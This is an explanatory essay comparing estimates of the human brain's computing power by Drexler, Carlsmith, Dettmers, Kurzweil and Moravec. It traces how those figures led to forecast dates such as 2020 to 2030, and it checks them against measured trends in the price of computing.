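Kurzweil and Drexler both assigned a thousandth of the brain to their hearing task, but Kurzweil's total is 10¹⁴ and Drexler's is 10¹². This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the programs they used. Watts was trying to match what particular brain regions do with sound, whereas Baidu's engineers needed only a correct transcript and could use whatever method took the least computation. On these figures, locating a voice takes a hundred times as much computation as understanding it, though it may not be a harder job for a brain.

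Drexler compared the share of the brain's activity used while performing a task with the compute needed to run a trained network. He estimated training separately, at about 10¹⁹ operations for speech or images and 10²¹ for translation. A 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine would take about three hours and twelve days respectively, while people take months or years to learn the same skills. He acknowledged that the networks of the time needed enormous amounts of data, while people can learn from single examples.

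### How much of the brain does a network's task use?

Drexler did not measure his brain fractions, and he invited readers to try their own. He argued that even loose limits lead to a firm conclusion. For the early stages of vision that most resemble an image network, he thought a fraction above a tenth or below a thousandth would be hard to defend. He used a thousandth for Inception. A tenth would have reduced the implied requirement for the brain to 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

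For the 10¹⁵ machine to equal only one brain, the fraction of the brain that transcribes speech would have to be a millionth, or about 100,000 of its 10¹¹ neurons. The fraction that sorts images would have to be a hundred-thousandth, or about a million neurons, which is no more than the number of fibres carrying the picture from one eye. It is hard to believe that the brain recognises objects with so few neurons.

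The estimate also depends on how the visual cortex's share of the brain is measured. Drexler used the volume of the cortex, while Carlsmith counts neurons and puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain. If it is 1%, and sorting images takes a hundredth of that, the implied requirement rises from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. But Drexler also ignored that the areas a person is using are more active than the rest. Accounting for this would raise the task's share of brain activity and lower the requirement.

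No brain does only the network's task, though these tests all depend on the assumption that one could. When a person looks at a photograph, signals from higher areas and from attention alter even the early stages of processing, so nobody can say which part of the activity is the "sorting". Transcribing speech involves hearing and some knowledge of language. Drexler was aware of this and included the uncertainty in his estimate of the fraction of the brain that the task uses. But if the network does its task less well than people do, a smaller fraction of the brain might be enough to match it, which would raise the estimate for the whole brain.

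### Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex

Carlsmith made the same comparison using EfficientNet-B2, another image classifier. It takes about 10⁹ operations per image, so processing ten images per second takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, the same as Drexler's figure for Inception. But Carlsmith's estimates for the whole brain range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of 30,000.

Two guesses account for most of this. One is how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like sorting images. The other is how many times more computation the network would need to sort them fully as well as a person. Drexler had no separate allowance for that shortfall. With it, the calculation becomes:

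**whole-brain requirement = 10¹⁰ × shortfall ÷ share of the brain used for the task**

In the middle case, Carlsmith assumes that sorting images uses 1% of the visual cortex. Since the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Carlsmith also assumes that a fully human-level network would need 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing this by the task's share of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

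| Case | Share of visual cortex used | Share of the whole brain | Shortfall | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The 0.3% in the last row stands for 1% of the primary visual cortex, the area where visual signals first reach the cortex. The shortfall accounts for a factor of 100 between the lowest and highest results, the share of visual cortex for a factor of about 30, and uncertainty about the size of the visual cortex for the remaining factor of 10. Every row uses the same 10¹⁰, the only number that comes from a real program.

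Carlsmith supposed that these networks fall short of human vision because small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool them and because they usually take in smaller images than the eye supplies. However, better training could correct some of the mistakes without making the finished network larger. Those corrections would need no extra computation, so the factor for them would be one. Nobody could measure the factor in 2020 because no network matched human vision.

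The share is no easier to estimate, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and neuroscientists have become less inclined to think that each region of the cortex specialises in one job. The comparison still has some basis, because networks trained to classify images are among the best predictors of activity in the visual cortex, and some of the features they detect resemble those its neurons respond to.

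Carlsmith calls the guesses "very made-up". They give a requirement well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if one assumes both that the network uses about a thousandth of the necessary computation and that the necessary computation would occupy only 1% of the primary visual cortex. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that a separate estimate for the whole brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is not much too low.

### Counting signals

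The separate estimate is the one on which Carlsmith relies most. Like Sandberg's objection to Moravec, it starts from the number of spikes:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second.
- Each arrival needs between 1 and 100 operations, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- Each of the 10¹¹ neurons also needs 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to settle whether it fires, which gives the same range again.
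- Learning probably fits within that range, since many of the changes involved are slow or rare.

Carlsmith rounds the total to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

The low end could be far too low if timing matters more than it does in these models. An owl's auditory neurons respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear, although each spike lasts about a millisecond. A model that updated every connection once a millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, would already need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. But the range could also be too high. Networks of thousands of neurons can behave as if they had only about ten independent variables, and a program might need to track only those.

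Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower number more convincing, and judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough for everything the brain does. He gave less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The case for an upper limit rests partly on the minimum energy needed to erase information, which limits an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary floating point operations per second. The brain might not use anything like ordinary arithmetic, however, so matching it could require more than this.

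Carlsmith made these judgements as a careful outsider trained in philosophy, and warns that the way the experts came to be interviewed may have favoured people who expected low requirements.

Other methods widen the range of estimates. Christiano compared how quickly the brain and a V100 chip move information, and thought the chip did at least as well, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) compared the brain's internal communication with that of eight supercomputers and got about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both estimates assume that the ratio of communication to calculation is similar in brains and computers. The same page lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, with a note that some do not look credible. Many of the highest are for emulation, in which a computer imitates the brain's own machinery. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated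 that emulation would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² if it included the electrical behaviour inside each neuron, and 10²⁵ if it also included each neuron's chemistry.

### Why Dettmers's estimate is so much higher

In a 2015 blog post, the deep-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated a lower bound of about 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is a million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and a billion times the 10¹² implied by Drexler's speech case.

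Dettmers started with dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. Experiments had shown that dendrites can produce their own spikes, so a neuron does more than add up its inputs. He therefore treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, the type of network then standard in image recognition, and compared the neuron's processing with two of that network's operations. One slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the input and adds up the weighted values. The other keeps the largest response from each neighbourhood.

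He then chose sizes for the filters. A granule cell, the most common type of neuron in the cerebellum, has about four dendrites. He assumed three branches per dendrite and five time steps, which makes a filter of 3 × 4 × 5. For a Purkinje cell, the largest type of neuron in the cerebellum, he used 10 × 1,000 × 5 and about 100,000 inputs. He got the five time steps by dividing the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object into video frames. He acknowledged that no single figure for time makes sense biologically.

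Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s averages about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. That is as much as the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses to sort ten photographs a second, and 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range for a neuron. Carlsmith did find one later result that also suggests a high figure. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues published a deep network that models a single neuron and uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

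Dettmers estimated how much computation it would take to imitate the way neurons work, while Drexler estimated how much is needed to get a result that people also get. If biologists discover that neurons are more complicated than they thought, Dettmers's estimate rises, but the computation needed to run Deep Speech 2 stays the same.

This also weakens Dettmers's criticism of Kurzweil. Dettmers describes Kurzweil as multiplying neurons, connections and a firing rate of 200 per second, and objects that newer neuroscience has made the calculation obsolete. That description resembles the uploading estimate of 10¹⁹ but does not fit the estimate from hearing, which depends on how much computation a program needs and the relative size of some brain regions.

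Dettmers responded to the success of vision programs that use little computation by arguing that naming a picture is a small part of seeing. A person looking out of a window may not know what a plant is called but can tell how old it is, how it would feel and how much water it needs. He also thought it naive to expect methods that need much less computation than the brain's, because brain tissue uses so much energy that evolution must have optimised it thoroughly. He conceded some truth in the reply that aircraft fly well without copying birds, but asked how much detail one could safely leave out.

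His point about seeing is a good reason to allow for a shortfall, as Carlsmith does, but it does not show that the shortfall is a factor of a million or more. His argument from evolution applies to living tissue, whose constraints computers do not share.

Dettmers's estimate also depends heavily on the cerebellum, which he thought does almost all of the brain's computing. Yet the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, according to Carlsmith, and a few people born without one have reportedly kept most of their intellectual abilities. The estimate is even less relevant to perception, because Dettmers names vision and hearing as exceptions to the cerebellum's role in processing information.

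### Requirements for hearing, vision and the whole brain

To estimate when machines will match human perception, a forecaster can use either the computing power a program needs for a specific task or a share of what the whole brain needs. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the cortex for hearing and language is about 1% of it, that cortex needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. Deep Speech 2 runs on 10⁹ FLOP/s, about 13 doublings less, because it produces transcripts and does nothing else that a listener does.

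The compute the program uses is the better guide to compute parity on one stated task, because that amount is known to be enough for the accuracy the program reaches. An estimate based on the share of the brain is better for a machine meant to hear or see as broadly as a person, though it inherits every uncertainty in the whole-brain figure. The visual cortex is 1% of the brain by neurons, or about 20% by Drexler's figure, so taking these shares of the whole-brain figure gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for vision.

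| What the estimate covers | Operations per second | Derived from | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearing:** transcribing one speaker (Deep Speech 2) | 10⁹ | The network's own arithmetic | Nothing, for this task alone |
| **Hearing:** locating sounds (Watts) | 10¹¹ | Experience with working software | The cost of fully human-level performance |
| **Hearing:** cortex for hearing and language | 10¹³ | Whole-brain figure of 10¹⁵ | The 1% share, and the 10¹⁵ itself |
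| **Vision:** sorting ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | The network's own arithmetic | That ten a second matches human speed |
| **Vision:** sorting them fully as well as people (Carlsmith) | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ | The same network | A shortfall of 10 to 1,000 times |
| **Vision:** the whole visual cortex | 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ | Whole-brain figure of 10¹⁵ | The 1% to 20% share, and the 10¹⁵ itself |
| **Whole brain:** from locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁴ | Watts's 10¹¹ | The 0.1% share |
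| **Whole brain:** from the cerebellum (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁵ | A simulation of 10⁴ neurons | That other neurons cost the same |
| **Whole brain:** Kurzweil's planning figure | 10¹⁶ | The two rows above and the retina | The safety margin |
| **Whole brain:** from trained networks (Drexler) | 10¹² to 10¹³ | The networks' own arithmetic | Brain shares of 0.1% to 1% |
| **Whole brain:** from the visual cortex (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | One network's arithmetic and neuron counts | The shortfall and the share of visual cortex |
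| **Whole brain:** from counting signals (Carlsmith) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Estimated numbers of neurons, connections and spikes | Operations per spike and per neuron |
| **Whole brain:** Carlsmith's overall view | 10¹⁵ | All of Carlsmith's methods together | The weight given to each |
| **Whole brain:** neurons as small networks (Dettmers) | 10²¹ | Numbers of neurons, dendrites and connections | Filter sizes, time steps and the level of detail |

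## Where do the years 2020 to 2030 come from?

The years 2020 to 2030 come from calculating how long computers would take to match the power of the human brain. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000) that personal computers were a million times too weak to do the brain's work, and that two or three more decades "at the present pace" would close the gap. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings. Starting from 2000, that would take until 2020 if computing power doubled every year, as it did in the 1990s, or until 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, as it did in the 1980s.

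By then he had been giving dates for a quarter of a century. The first was 1986.

### Ten years and a million dollars

In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated that the brain had the computing power of a million PDP-10s, or about 10¹² operations a second. A small computer built around the LSI-11, a processor that sold for under $500 in bulk, cost about $1,000 with enough memory. He rated it only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand of these computers, with about a thousandth of the power he estimated for the brain.

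The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate a thousandfold fall would take fifteen years, but Moravec expected it in ten. Cheap processors were about to spread into washing machines, televisions and cars, much as transistors had spread through portable radios, and he thought mass production would cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years. A further tenfold fall in the next five would bring the price of human-equivalent computing power to about $1 million in 1986. Moravec recalled thirty years later that an earlier draft, from 1974, had called for an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, with a million single-chip computers wired together for a few billion dollars.

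In the 1978 revision, Moravec also supposed that programming would keep pace, so that machines able to think as well as people would appear along with the hardware. Another 15 years would bring them down to the price of a pocket calculator, soon after 2000. His usual trend only takes a $1 million machine down to $1,000 in 15 years, and a calculator already cost $5 in 1976. He was counting on cheap robot labour to make prices fall faster.

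Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, was more cautious. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total. If prices fell tenfold every five years, the cost would drop to $10 million after twenty years, by the start of the 21st century. This is at least ten years later than his other forecast of the same period, although both assumed the same computing requirement. Starting from supercomputer prices made the initial cost a hundred times larger, which adds ten years. Leaving out the boom in cheap processors adds five more, and the larger budget takes five off.

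The same essay also estimates a date without using prices. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Technology had advanced in 30-year steps, from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so Moravec expected truly smart machines by 2010. The argument is weak because he chose which inventions to match with which animals.

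### A $1,000 computer by 2030

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised the requirement to 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that, if the rate of improvement continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have that much power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The prices differ by a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings, and the dates by a little more than twenty years. He was therefore assuming that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months or slightly longer.

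In 2004 Moravec recalled this forecast differently, as a $10,000 computer "by about 2020 or 2030". His 1988 book predicted a $1,000 personal computer and gave only the year 2030. The two versions are compatible, because on the book's trend a $10,000 machine should arrive about five years before a $1,000 one, or around 2025. But anyone who relies on the 2004 version will wrongly date the 2020 to 2030 window to 1988.

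The supercomputer half of the forecast came true early. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. By then he had decided that a brain needs ten times that speed.

A more exact year, 2028, also comes from the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in *Mind Children*. Readers have since disagreed about whether Moravec meant intelligence or only computing power. His forecast that includes prices is clearly about computing power, and he seems to have allowed about fifty years for machines to surpass people in every important way.

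### The 2020s

Moravec's 1998 requirement of 10¹⁴ instructions per second was ten times his 1988 figure, but the end date stayed at 2030 because computers were improving faster. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that personal computers went from 10 MIPS in 1993 to over 100 in 1997, doubling about every 14 months. Matching the brain's 100 million MIPS would take a further millionfold increase, or twenty doublings. Starting from 1997, computers would reach that level in 2017 if their power doubled every year, in about 2020 if it doubled every 14 months, and in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months. These machines cost a few thousand dollars, so a $1,000 version would take another year or two. Moravec settled on "the 2020s" for cheap machines and "before 2030" for home computers.

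The date slipped 31 years, from 1986 to 2017, partly because he had misjudged the starting price. In 1976 he believed that $1,000 already bought nearly 1 MIPS, but by his 1998 account a low-end personal computer reached that price only in 1990. This error explains 14 of the 31 years. The other 17 years come from changes he made to the calculation between 1976 and 1998. He raised the requirement a hundredfold and cut the budget from $1 million to $1,000, which together add nearly 17 doublings.

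In a 2009 passage that Grace (2015) quotes, Moravec pushed the date back again. He wrote that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and he thought they needed another 20 or 30 years, which means 2029 to 2039. His figures do show a slowdown, since growth from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 10,000 in 2009 is a doubling only every 22 months. However, Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown and found that hardware prices in 2015 were in line with Moravec's 1998 graph.

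### Kurzweil and Bostrom

Kurzweil's first date came before Moravec's 2020s. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, Kurzweil (1992) estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and compared it with the Ricoh RN100, a computer whose circuits imitated neurons directly. The Ricoh machine was 150 million times too slow, or about 27 doublings short. Kurzweil argued that both the number of circuit elements and the speed of each would double every 18 months, so computing power would quadruple in that time, which is a doubling every nine months. This gave him 2012 for a personal machine. If power doubled every 18 months instead, the gap would close in about 2033.

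In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved the requirement to 10¹⁶ operations a second and moved the date back. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that Kurzweil expected computers to reach this level by 2020. Rathi counts the prediction as met because the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku sustained 488 petaFLOPS, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but adds that such power was not yet available for ordinary use. But comparing the hourly price of this much computing with the pay of a well-paid employee gives almost the same year. Grace priced 10¹⁶ operations a second at about $1,000 an hour in 2015 and expected the price to fall to $100 an hour about four years later.

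Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) when the world's best computer would be powerful enough, whatever it cost. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The US government had ordered one twice as fast for $94 million. With Moravec's requirement of 10¹⁴, he got 2004 if speed doubled every year and 2008 if it doubled every 18 months. With an upper figure of 10¹⁷, which assumes that every connection in the brain carries a hundred signals a second, he got 2015 or 2024. AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for a machine that powerful.

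Bostrom thought Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, had little predictive force beyond about 2012, and both dates for his upper figure fall after that. His later article *When Machines Outsmart Humans* uses a slower doubling time of two years but still has the best supercomputer passing the upper estimate before 2019. A slower trend alone cannot make the date earlier than 2024, so he must have started from a faster machine or a lower requirement.

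| Forecast | Requirement (operations per second) | Budget | Trend | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million | 100-fold in five years, then tenfold in five | 1986 |
| Moravec, 1978 | 10¹² | $10 million | Tenfold every five years | By the 21st century |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Doubling about every 18 months | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | The same | By 2030 |
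| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | A personal machine | Doubling every nine months | 2012 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | Doubling about every year | The 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | The best supercomputer | Doubling every 12 or 18 months | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁷ | The best supercomputer | The same | 2015 or 2024 |
| Moravec, 2000 | 10¹⁴ | A personal computer | A million-fold in 20 to 30 years | 2020 to 2030 |
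| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | No price in Rathi's account | Not in Rathi's account | By 2020 |
| Moravec, 2009, quoted by Grace | 10¹⁴ | A home computer | 10,000-fold in 20 to 30 years | 2029 to 2039 |

### Why $1,000?

In 1998 Moravec and Bostrom largely agreed about supercomputers. Moravec wrote that the largest were within a factor of a hundred of the brain and that their successors ten years later would be "more than powerful enough". But he did not expect anyone to use them to imitate a human. Physicists needed such machines for simulations that cheaper computers could not run, and he saw no reason to tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans". He later made the same point about robot vehicles. A robot's computer could at best replace a driver worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least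 $500 an hour.

That argument rules out the supercomputer, but it doesn't justify a price of $1,000. A machine that works 40 hours a week for three years works about 6,200 hours, which at $10 an hour is worth about $62,000. Grace makes the same objection starting from the price, noting that a $1,000 brain working those hours costs about 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times as much. So by Moravec's own reasoning, a buyer should be willing to pay far more than $1,000 and should get the machine years earlier.

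People also spend money on machines for reasons other than saving wages. Moravec noted that computer companies had lent their best hardware to chess programs for decades because the publicity was worth millions of dollars. A laboratory might likewise spend heavily to be the first to match human hearing or sight. The $1,000 threshold makes more sense for estimating when such machines will become common, especially in household robots, than when the first one will appear.

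### What else has to hold

A date in the 2020s for a home computer that does the brain's work needs five things:

- Buyers wait until the hardware costs about $1,000.
- Price-performance goes on doubling every 12 to 18 months for two or three decades.
- Programs are efficient enough to do the brain's work in 10¹⁴ operations a second.
- Memory grows as fast as speed.
- The software is ready when the hardware is.

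Moravec used history to argue that the price trend would continue. In the mid-1970s, when chips held about ten thousand components, engineers had warned that heat, stray charges and the wavelength of light would soon stop progress. The industry solved those problems and progress sped up. He thought similar warnings in 1996 would also prove wrong. But he expected existing techniques to last only another decade, up to chips with over 100,000 MIPS, a thousandth of his figure for the brain. That covers ten of the twenty doublings. For the other ten, he looked to devices such as single-electron transistors, which researchers had demonstrated mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero.

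Moravec's rule of thumb for memory was that computers have about one megabyte for every MIPS, a ratio that had held since the 1940s. Buyers maintain it by spending each extra dollar on speed or memory, whichever would help more. The first Macintosh had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and seemed fast. The last model with that processor had four megabytes, and Moravec found it "intolerably slow". If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That fits the ratio exactly for a brain with a speed of 100 million MIPS, although the one byte was a guess. Kurzweil expected memory to lag. He predicted that a personal computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 but would not be able to store all the brain's connection strengths until 2019.

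Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ assumes efficient programs that take shortcuts, but Bostrom pointed out that in 1998 nobody knew enough about the cortex to write them. If researchers can learn the shortcuts only by first building a whole working brain, the first such machine would have to run without them and would need closer to 10¹⁷.

Moravec stopped assuming that software would arrive with the hardware. According to the subtitle of his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, robots with computers that run 100 trillion instructions a second will start to rival human intelligence "by 2050". He expected computers that powerful in homes before 2030, which leaves about twenty years for everything else.

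### Dates for perception alone

All the dates in the table are for hardware equal to a whole brain. Seeing and hearing need less computing power. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec took the visual cortex to be about a tenth of the brain, and used this to reconcile his estimate of 100,000 PDP-10s for vision with his estimate of a million for the whole brain.

The calculation behind the 2020 to 2030 window, with its million-fold gap in 2000, gives these dates for the smaller requirements derived earlier, counting one instruction for each operation:

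| What the computer has to do | Operations per second | Date for a personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| The work of the whole brain (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 2020 to 2030 |
| The work of the visual cortex, at a tenth of the brain | 10¹³ | 2017 to 2025 |
| Locate sounds (Watts) | 10¹¹ | 2010 to 2015 |
| Sort ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | 2007 to 2010 |
| Transcribe one speaker, or match the retina | 10⁹ | 2003 to 2005 |

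The dates are even earlier for more expensive computers. In a 1991 text for the arts festival Ars Electronica, Moravec equated the retina's billion operations a second with the power of one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer, and the brain with ten thousand of them. By that estimate, anyone who could afford a Cray 2 already had enough computing power to match the retina. The rows for images and speech use trained networks that did not exist in the 2000s, so they show when an ordinary computer could have run such networks if they had been available.

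Moravec expected machines to match human perception relatively late. His 1998 paper compares advancing computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was already under water and chess was going under. Hand-eye coordination was among the highest peaks, which he expected the water to cover "within another half century", or by about 2048. In *Mind Children* he imagined a robot of about 2038 that would reason far better than people, but whose senses and movements would "probably" be only comparable to theirs. Neither passage suggests that he expected perception to reach human level as soon as computers had enough power for it.

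### Did Moravec predict this in 1976?

An older version of Wikipedia's article on *Moravec's paradox* traces the forecast further back. The paradox is the observation that engineers can get a computer to play checkers far more easily than to perceive the world as a small child does. According to the article, computers of the 2020s were hundreds of millions of times faster than those of the 1970s, which was at last enough to begin to handle perception, "as Moravec had predicted in 1976".

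Moravec argued in the 1970s that computer vision was failing mainly for lack of power, and that more power would help, but his forecasts were for dates well before 2020. In the 1976 essay, he forecast that computers could close the gap in power with the whole brain in ten years, and his figures put vision sooner. He estimated that sight needed the power of 100,000 PDP-10s, a hundred times what $1 million could buy, and he expected prices to fall that far in five years, by 1981. His higher figure of 1.6 million PDP-10s gives about 1987. The latest date in the 1978 revision is soon after 2000, for pocket calculators.

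The size of the speed-up does not fit Moravec's 1976 estimate either. He thought a million times the power of a PDP-10 would be enough for the whole brain, so if perception needed computers hundreds of millions of times faster, his estimate was at least a hundred times too low. The 2020s come from his 1998 paper, where he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of an entire brain in that decade.

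## How much does the date move when the hardware assumptions change?

Moravec's date depends on how much computing power a brain needs, what a buyer will pay for it and how quickly prices fall. In his 1998 paper, he put the power available to a single AI or robotics program that year at 500 MIPS and the whole brain's requirement at 10⁸ MIPS, so the computers of 1998 were 200,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes 17.6 doublings. The gap closes in about 2016 if power doubles every 12 months, in 2024 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubles every 24 months. A date between 2020 and 2030 needs a doubling time of roughly 15 to 22 months.

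The example starts from 500 MIPS for $1,000 in 1998, which is a little generous. Moravec gives no price for the 500 MIPS machine, but he thought AI researchers' computers had been at their cheapest in 1990, so by 1998 they probably cost more than $1,000. If this one cost $3,000, every date for a $1,000 machine would be 1.6 doublings later, or just over two years at 18 months per doubling.

### Changing the requirement and the budget

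| Requirement | Budget | Doublings needed | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 10⁸ MIPS | $1,000 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| Ten times more, 10⁹ MIPS | $1,000 | 20.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
| A hundred times more, 10¹⁰ MIPS | $1,000 | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| Vision alone, 10⁶ MIPS | $1,000 | 11.0 | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Vision alone, 10⁷ MIPS | $1,000 | 14.3 | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
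| Whole brain, 10⁸ MIPS | $1 million | 7.6 | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 |
| Whole brain, 10⁸ MIPS | $10 million | 4.3 | 2002 | 2004 | 2007 |

If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by five years and a hundredfold increase delays it by ten. Kurzweil's requirement for the brain, 10¹⁶ operations a second (10¹⁰ MIPS), is a hundred times Moravec's, so using it delays the date by about a decade.

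The table has two rows for vision because Moravec's estimates changed. *Natural Language Processing* (Zadrozny, 1996) reports his earlier figures of 10⁵ MIPS for a monkey's visual system, 10⁶ for a human's and 10⁷ for the whole human brain. In 1998 Moravec raised the whole-brain figure to 10⁸, which puts human vision at 10⁷ if it remains a tenth of the total. Comparing the old vision figure with the new brain figure would put vision ten years ahead of the whole brain at 18 months per doubling, but about five of those years come only from the revision. With matching figures, computers have enough power for human vision three to seven years before they have enough for the whole brain.

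Raising the budget from $1,000 to $10 million removes 13.3 doublings and makes the middle date twenty years earlier, 2004 instead of 2024. As a rough check, if $1,000 bought 500 MIPS, $10 million should have bought 5 million MIPS, but Moravec wrote that the largest machines of 1998 did "a few million" for tens of millions of dollars. Big machines therefore cost several times more per operation than the example assumes, which would make the date a few years later. For vision, which needs 10⁶ MIPS, $10 million was already more than enough.

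Lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 moves the whole-brain date by nearly 18 years on a budget of $1,000, but by only four on a budget of $10 million. Grace gives a more extreme case from Sandberg and Bostrom's work on brain emulation. They estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power, first using the price trend for ordinary computers and then the trend for supercomputers. For 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the dates were 2042 and 2019. For 10²⁵ FLOP/s, they were 2087 and 2044, a difference of 43 years.

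### What prices did

Until about 2010, the price of computing power fell nearly as fast as Moravec hoped. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four sets of historical data and concludes that the computing power a dollar could buy grew tenfold roughly every four years over the previous 25 years, doubling about every 14 months. Two of the four data sets draw heavily on Moravec's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

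The economist William Nordhaus's estimates of computing growth show that extending a past trend can produce a badly wrong forecast. He found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then about 80% a year from 1980. A forecaster in 1980 who extended the previous twenty years would have assumed a doubling time of more than two and a half years, but it was 14 months over the next twenty.

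Progress then slowed. AI Impacts found that between about 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. If the worked example uses 14-month doublings up to 2011 and this slower rate afterwards, the whole-brain date moves to between 2031 and 2044. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, measured a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips, the processors that now run most AI programs. Using that rate after 2011 gives a date of about 2028.

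More recent measurements focus on chips sold for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the specifications of 102 chips that NVIDIA, the dominant maker, released between 2007 and 2025. The speed of these chips doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years. Their launch prices also rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly. Epoch AI's newest figures weight each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and cover purchases from 2023 to the end of 2025.

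| Hardware and period | Measured by | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general, about 1990 to 2015 | AI Impacts | 1.2 years |
| Cheapest hardware, about 2011 to 2017 | AI Impacts | 3 to 5 years |
| Graphics chips, 2006 to 2021 | Epoch AI | 2.5 years |
| NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025, 32-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| NVIDIA data-centre chips, 2007 to 2025, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2.0 years |
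| AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's estimated doubling time of 1.7 years has a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years, but progress was less steady than even that range suggests. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have given a doubling time of about twelve years.

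### When $1,000 first bought 10¹⁴ operations a second

On most of these trends, $1,000 should first buy computing power equal to Moravec's estimate for the human brain in the late 2020s or later. By one count, it already did in September 2018, when NVIDIA released the RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card for video games. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 20 Series* gives its launch price as $999.

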